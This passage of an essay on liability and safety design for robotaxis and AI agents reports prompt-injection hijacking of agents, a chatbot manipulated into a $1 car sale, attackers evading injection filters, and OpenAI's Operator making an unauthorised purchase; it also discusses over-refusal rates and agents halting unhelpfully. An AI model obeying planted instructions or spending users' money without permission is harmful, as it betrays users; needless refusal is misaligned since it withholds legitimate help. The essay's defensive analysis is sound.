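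A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit by making the company pay any outsider's share of the fault, as it must for a defective product in Europe, while still reducing the claim for the victim's own fault. In the table with the $60,000 feature, this rule is the same as pure comparative negligence with joint and several liability once the company is at fault. The company would pay $128,000, more than twice the cost of the feature. It would still reject a $150,000 feature, though society would gain $50,000 from it.

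Fraud is a more practical problem. If every contact leads to a payment, someone could deliberately drive into a robotaxi or step in front of one at low speed. Fraudsters already stage crashes with human drivers. Robotaxis are a worse target in one respect, because their cameras record everything around them, but a recording of a deliberate crash would not help the company under a rule that ignores fault and cause. A workable law would need an exception for people who cause contact on purpose. Courts would then have to judge intent in a few cases, but that is much less work than dividing fault in all of them.

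### Whether higher costs would slow a safer technology

If robotaxi companies had to pay for other people's mistakes, they would charge more for rides and might expand more slowly. People who would have taken a robotaxi might then drive themselves, which is more dangerous.

Waymo's record allows a rough estimate of the added cost. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance. In a crash between two of them, each is on average responsible for about half the loss, so a human-driven fleet would pay for the equivalent of about 50 crashes. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes, or 18, and would pay for all of them under contact responsibility. It now pays for the equivalent of about four (8% of 50), judging by earlier insurance data that show 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. TheLHS change might more than quadruple Waymo's injury costs but still leave them well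 below those of a human-driven fleet. The estimate ignores differences in crash severity and in the share of crashes that involve only one vehicle.

The objection is stronger for a company whose cars are only somewhat safer than people. By the same calculation, a fleet with 60 crashes would pay for all 60, which is more than a human-driven fleet with 100 crashes would pay. One way to avoid charging the safer fleet more would be to make carmakers pay for accidents involving conventional cars as well.

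Small companies might also have trouble buying insurance. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, attributes this concern to Marchant and Lindor's *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012) and replies that similar predictions have failed before. In 1993, the common view was that advanced systems such as adaptive cruise control would be uninsurable without legal limits on liability, but companies went on to sell them for 25 years without any. The essay adds that insurers can price a predictable liability more easily than the chance of a verdict like the one in *Benavides*. Abraham and Rabin also expect little effect on innovation, because the likely profits are large and the cost of their fund would be steady.

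Changing Lanes proposes that states deny permits to companies that do not accept full liability for incidents while their systems are driving. No jurisdiction has formally adopted such a rule. The essay does not explain how the rule would treat crashes that someone else starts, so the rule may require much less than Wansley's proposal. The essay praises Waymo for accepting responsibility for its driving system, but a company can accept that responsibility and still blame a cyclist or a passenger for a particular injury.

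A company's promise to accept liability can also be narrower than it sounds. Mercedes-Benz executives said in 2022 that the company would take legal responsibility when its Drive Pilot system was driving. Its later subscription terms left drivers responsible for their own actions and limited what the company could owe. This is a good reason to put a duty to pay in a permit or statute, which the company can't change.

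### Chatbots and agents

Wansley's point about investment applies to AI agents too. When the bakery lost its payroll data to a prompt injection, the bookkeeping service bore 15% of the loss under several liability. At that share, a $60,000 safeguard that prevented $200,000 in thefts would save the service only $30,000, so the service would not install it. If the service also had to cover the attacker's share, it would have a financial reason to install the safeguard.

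The contact rule itself is much harder to transfer to chatbots. A collision leaves damage and usually has a known time and place. No similar event separates the harms a chatbot contributed to from those it did not. If OpenAI had to pay whenever someone who used ChatGPT was later hurt, it would pay for many injuries that had nothing to do with the chatbot. To exclude those, someone would have to investigate what caused each injury, which is often the most disputed question in these cases.

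In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three ways to handle harm from AI agents: ordinary liability, immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems, and no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Haykel recommends finding ways to combine them.

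One of Haykel's examples suits no-fault compensation well. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. He had logged the agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details, and OpenAI's safeguard against unapproved purchases failed. The loss was too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and what had happened was clear from the records. Haykel argues more broadly that agents can cause harm even when their design was not grossly negligent, so a rule based on fault may leave some victims with nothing.

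Paying regardless of fault can reward people who trick an AI on purpose. In December 2023, people manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. If the dealership had to honour whatever its chatbot agreed to, they could have bought the car at that price. Someone could also plant instructions for their own AI agent to read, have it send money to an accomplice and then claim the loss. This fraud would be less risky than staging a robotaxi crash, which is also easier to see on video.

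Attackers also adapt to safeguards. A car feature that handles red-light runners keeps working because those drivers aren't trying to defeat it, but a filter against prompt injection may stop working once attackers learn to get past it. If the $60,000 safeguard would have prevented $200,000 in thefts over a year but attackers got around it after three months, it would prevent only about $50,000. Even a company that had to pay for every theft would then be right not to buy it. Full liability would still encourage precautions that are harder to evade, such as keeping the payroll out of the agent's reach.

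Credit cards are an encouraging precedent. American law limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised charges to $50, so card companies and merchants bear most of the cost of fraud by outsiders. This gives them strong reasons to detect fraud, although thieves keep changing their methods. But card companies can also limit their losses, because each card has a spending limit and the company can freeze it within seconds.

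A car can hit only so many people, but a hijacked agent with access to an employer's files could expose the bank details of tens of thousands. Insurers might refuse to cover a company that had to pay for all of that harm regardless of fault. One answer, based on Abraham and Rabin's limits on payments, is to compensate each victim automatically up to a fixed sum. The number of victims would still be unpredictable, so the law might also need to limit the total payment for each incident. Victims with larger losses would have to sue under the ordinary rules, and the attacker's share of the fault could again reduce what they receive.

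## How far AI systems should be designed to absorb violations

Under any liability rule, engineers have to decide in advance how much of other people's rule-breaking their system should cope with. They can design it to anticipate violations, to avoid harm when one happens, and to limit the damage when avoidance fails. A driverless taxi, for example, can slow on green when a car on the side street is coming too fast to stop, and it can brake for a pedestrian who has already stepped out. If it can't stop in time, it can still lose speed before the impact and then stay where it is until somebody has checked under the wheels. A Cruise robotaxi did only part of this in 2023, when it braked hard but then dragged a woman who was trapped underneath it.

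Road engineers already work this way under the Safe System approach, which grew partly out of Sweden's Vision Zero policy of 1997. Its premise is that people will make mistakes and the human body can survive only so much force, so the designers of roads, vehicles and speed limits have to keep ordinary mistakes from killing anyone. At a crossroads, a driver who ignores a red light can hit another car side-on at full speed. A roundabout there would make everyone slow down, and cars that collided would usually meet at a shallow angle. The driver who failed to give way would still be at fault, but the other driver would be much more likely to survive.

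A roundabout only slightly inconveniences careful drivers, but precautions in AI systems are often a bigger burden because they can slow down everyone who uses the system and create new dangers.

### What a driving system assumes about other people

A self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway can't stop the cars on either side from steering into it. Engineers therefore have to set limits on what its software assumes other drivers will do.

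Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed five rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and they present RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. Under RSS, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others have not given it. It must be careful where it can't see well, and it must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

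To avoid hitting the car in front, a car needs a safe following distance, which RSS calculates from a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The gap must be long enough for the rear car to stop anyway:

safe gap = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

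Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's speed. The rear car's response time is *t*. It accelerates at a rate of at most *a* during that time, then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The hardest braking expected of the front car is *B*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 6 m/s². It travels 10.25 metres before braking and 36.75 metres while braking, for a total of 47 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 22 metres. The rear car's braking rate matches the one in a driver model that *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) takes from a UN regulation. The other values are illustrative.

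Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, and the choice makes a large difference.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe gap at about 45 mph |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 13.7 metres |
| 8 m/s² | 22 metres |
| 10 m/s² | 27 metres |
| No limit | 47 metres |

If engineers assume the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s² and it brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car can keep the distance the formula requires and still hit it, at a relative speed of up to about 19 mph. If they assume no limit, the rear car must leave enough room to stop as if the front car were stationary. A lane would then carry only about half as many cars as it would with 22-metre gaps, and other drivers would keep moving into the space.

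Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that no single set of values suits every road. A gap long enough for an icy hill would make the car unacceptably slow on dry, flat pavement. They suggest dividing driving conditions into narrow categories and proving the car safe in each, though the car could still pick the wrong category. They also found a flaw in the formula. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, but if the rear car has better brakes, they can collide before either has stopped.

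### Right of way is given, not taken

Under RSS, a green light gives a car priority but does not allow it to ignore someone in the way. A car approaching on green must brake, if it has room, for a driver who has run a red light and is stuck in the junction.

When a pedestrian is waiting at a red signal, a car may drive past at normal speed on the assumption that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out too late for it to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS. A court might expect more care if the pedestrian were a child.

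The taxi in the hypothetical case would have broken these rules twice. It reacted too late to the motorist who ran the red light, and then it swerved to avoid one crash and caused another.

Responsibility under RSS differs from a share of fault. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* accepts that, under the company's definitions, the car with priority can be solely responsible even where most people would also blame the driver who pulled out in front of it. This makes sense for designing a car, because the other driver's mistake doesn't excuse the software's failure to brake, but it would be a poor way to divide a loss.

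### A standard for what is foreseeable

In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that models such as RSS must take into account. It lists common situations and the movements that matter in each, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake. Engineers then set a limit for each movement to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. One of the standard's situations is a pedestrian crossing without a crosswalk, so a company that followed it would have to account for jaywalkers, which Uber did not do before the fatal crash in Tempe.

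Certad and colleagues also show how hard it can be to choose the limits. They took the most extreme value of each movement from nearly three hours of drone video of a German university campus. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the vehicle in front never braked harder than about 2 m/s². With that figure, the RSS formula would give a safe gap of zero, because the vehicle in front would seem to need much more room to stop than the car behind. Presumably nobody made an emergency stop during the filming. Limits taken from a short recording of ordinary traffic can leave out the behaviour that matters most.

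IEEE 2846 covers only a minimum set of assumptions, which regulators or manufacturers have to refine, according to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024). *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard has no compliance test and does not specify how the automated car should behave. The standard also leaves out errors of perception and prediction, such as the Uber system's repeated misclassification of Elaine Herzberg. Following it is therefore only modest evidence that a company's car is safe.

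### When caution causes the crash

On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. According to Understanding AI, four vehicles got round it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a Honda SUV entering the freeway tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

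When a driverless car reaches the limits of what it can do, stopping is sensible on many city streets, but on a freeway, stopping shifts the danger to other drivers. The Honda driver may have been careless, but people joining a freeway don't expect a car to be parked just beyond the ramp. Waymo should have planned for its own routing errors as well as other people's mistakes, for example by having the car continue to the next exit if it could do so safely.

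The same problem has appeared elsewhere. In March 2026, a passenger in Miami reported that a Waymo had braked hard at the edge of its service area and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes. In early April, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, had warned that when every car has the same computer driver, one fault can affect a whole fleet at once. In late May, Waymo suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places while it reconsidered how its cars handle construction zones, according to SFist's *Report as Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026).

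Unexplained braking is a smaller version of the same problem. Understanding AI suggests that "phantom braking", or stopping for something that isn't there, may have occurred in two crashes where another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. One of these is the crash in which the Waymo had stopped for a possible emergency vehicle.

Software that brakes on weaker evidence will hit fewer pedestrians but will also brake more often for harmless things like shadows. Uber's engineers added a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms, and the delay used up most of the time their car had left to brake for Herzberg. Better sensors and better prediction can reduce both collisions and false alarms. Slowing gently at the first sign of trouble can also help, because a false alarm then delays the car by only a few seconds and the driver behind has time to react.

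### Whether people take advantage of cautious machines

A car that always gives way may also encourage people to break the rules. Millard-Ball (2018) analysed this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians with the right of way often still let cars go first, because the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. Pedestrians who know that a driverless car will stop can step out whenever it has room to brake.

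Suppose that crossing at once saves a pedestrian ten seconds, and that she would give up ten million seconds to avoid being hit. Stepping out makes sense only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. She might be that sure of a driverless car, though not of a human driver. In Millard-Ball's model, cities could become friendlier to people on foot, while driverless cars would be slow enough in busy streets to put off potential buyers.

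Some drivers already behave as the model predicts. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a woman says she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop.

Recordings of traffic provide better evidence. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of another human driver. The typical gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. Most of the difference remained when the researchers compared only cars travelling at similar speeds.

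These cut-ins may be less dangerous than they sound. The typical driver who cut in was going about 4 mph faster than the Waymo, so was pulling away from it. Gaps under five metres were also rarer in front of Waymos, at 9.1% of cases compared with 14.4%. Alhuraish and colleagues can't tell whether drivers were deliberately exploiting the Waymo or had correctly judged that it would brake smoothly. Either way, they recommend that automated cars leave at least two more metres when a car in the next lane might cut in.

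The evidence on pedestrians is mixed. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used near misses in six American cities to train computer models of pedestrian behavior. In the models, pedestrians reacted sooner to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones, crossed in front of them more slowly and gave way to them more often. These results suggest that pedestrians are wary of automated vehicles rather than inclined to exploit them. But the yielding rates come from simulated encounters, and people in a near miss may behave differently from people deciding whether to step out in front of a distant car.

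Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible remedy by programming a small vehicle to become more likely to give way as a pedestrian came closer, but always with some chance of carrying on. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of the 572 recorded moments when the two were on course to meet. The volunteers behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a three-second delay. This is less surprising given that the vehicle moved at under half a mile per hour and a person on board could stop it. Three emergency stops involved volunteers who said they had been deliberately testing that person.

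A company would be unwise to copy this on a public road. It would be choosing to risk hitting people to save time, and its software would be proof of that choice. Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle might discourage pedestrians just by coming uncomfortably close, which is safer but still frightening for someone old or unsteady.

Waymo's cars have become more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes them bending traffic laws and acting impatiently toward pedestrians. A year earlier, a Washington Post journalist had recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024). Making a car less willing to stop may deter some people from exploiting it, but it also endangers people who, like him, are obeying the rules.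 Fining drivers who repeatedly cut off robotaxis, using the cars' own recordings as evidence, would be a fairer deterrent.

### Precautions for AI agents

Developers of AI agents should expect some of the web pages and emails their agents read to contain planted instructions. They should keep those instructions from taking effect and limit what a hijacked agent can do.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes controls that usually work from controls that enforce a fixed rule. A classifier that looks for suspicious text is the first kind, and attackers can keep trying until something gets past it. Safeguards made Claude Opus 4.6 harder to hijack, but an attacker given 200 attempts still succeeded at least once more than half the time, so these safeguards alone don't justify trusting such an agent with a payroll file.

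A fixed rule can work even if the model is fooled. An email agent might be limited to recipients the user has approved, or a browsing agent might work without being logged in to the user's accounts. A design called CaMeL goes further. It turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside material, then tracks where each piece of data came from. For the bakery looking for cheaper flour, a web page could supply a price, even a false one, but could not add a step that sends the payroll file to a stranger.

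This protection makes agents somewhat less useful. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the 2025 paper that introduced CaMeL, reports that an agent using it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent with no such protection. For the bakery, keeping its bank details safe would easily justify failing at seven more tasks in every hundred. For an agent that only summarises public news, the protection might not be worth having.

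Limited permissions have a similar drawback. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting access only when a task needs it and withdrawing it immediately afterwards, but notes that this works poorly for recurring tasks. An agent that updates a calendar from someone's inbox every morning would have to ask for access each time.

If an agent takes 200 actions a week and asks its user to confirm each one, at five seconds a time, she spends about 17 minutes a week clicking "yes". After a while she will probably stop reading the requests, which matters more than the lost time. If the agent asks only before it pays someone or sends a file outside the business, she may see four requests a week and read them all.

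Safeguards against jailbreaks can also block honest users. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers had cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while adding nearly 24% to computing costs and raising refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that increase would mean 380,000 more refusals daily. Most of those users could rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a nurse who needs to know about an overdose may not have time.

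Refusing or stopping is therefore not always safe for an agent, just as it is not always safe for a car. An agent that cancels the bakery's old flour order and then halts because the new supplier's page looks suspicious could leave the bakery with no flour. It would do better to check the new supplier before cancelling the old order.

### Whether a rule-breaker's safety may count for less

Sometimes a system can't protect everyone, and its designers must decide whether a person who broke a rule should get less protection. In 2023 researchers at the Technical University of Munich published a planning algorithm for automated cars that weighs the risk each possible path poses to everyone nearby. Responsibility is one of the algorithm's ethical principles, and one simple way to include it would be to multiply the risk to whoever caused the danger by a number below one.

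Suppose a jaywalker steps out in front of a car. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 10% chance of seriously injuring her. If it swerves, it has a 4% chance of seriously injuring a cyclist who is riding lawfully. The car swerves if its software weights both people's risks equally, but stays in its lane if the software multiplies the jaywalker's risk by 0.3, which lowers it to 3%. Over 100 such emergencies, staying in the lane would seriously injure about ten people instead of four.

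The argument for the lower weight is that the cyclist did nothing to create the danger, so moving it onto him would be unfair even if it reduced total injuries. People might also step out less often if they knew cars would not put others at risk to save them.

In 2017, Germany's government-appointed ethics commission on automated driving issued rules that, as Koopman and Widen summarise them, forbid software that decides which particular road users to harm in an unavoidable crash. The commission allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but said that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. This principle most clearly protects someone standing on the pavement, and it does not support treating a jaywalker's injury as less serious than anyone else's.

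RSS protects the cyclist without giving less weight to the jaywalker. It lets a car break traffic laws to escape a collision, but not if doing so causes a separate accident. Mobileye's *Paving the way toward safer roads for all* explains that software might misjudge which crash would be less severe, for example by missing a baby in the back seat. Mobileye says the rule could change if society wanted cars to choose the lesser crash. The company left out this option, under which whoever started the chain of events would be responsible for all of it.

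In the example, RSS and the lower weight both keep the car in its lane. They differ when braking hard for the jaywalker would only jolt the passengers or risk a minor bump from behind. RSS requires the car to brake unless that would cause another crash. A car that gave her safety a low enough weight might brake more gently and hit her harder. These situations are probably much more common than choices between two victims, so the weight would matter most when nobody else was in serious danger.

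There are other strong reasons not to use one. A car has about a second to decide who is to blame, and it may not know that the signal was broken, that the pedestrian is nine years old, or that she stepped into the road to get round a blocked pavement. Serious injury is also far too harsh a penalty for jaywalking.

The burden would fall mostly on people outside cars. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission report recommending that no category of road user should face a higher risk because of automated vehicles, even if total harm falls. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians "may not be acceptable".

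Designers can give rule-breakers less protection without deciding that their lives matter less. Uber's designers had not planned for pedestrians outside crosswalks, so their system protected Herzberg less than someone in a crosswalk, even though it did not assign her life a lower value. Testing a car as thoroughly with jaywalkers and red-light runners as with people who obey the rules would probably save more lives than deciding what it should do in a rare dilemma.

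The best rule is to give a rule-breaker's injury as much weight as anyone else's, but not to protect that person by putting someone uninvolved in serious danger. Likewise, a chatbot user who has got round a safeguard to obtain dangerous instructions has no right to more of them, but if he then writes that he has swallowed pills, the chatbot should direct him to emergency help as quickly as it would anyone else.
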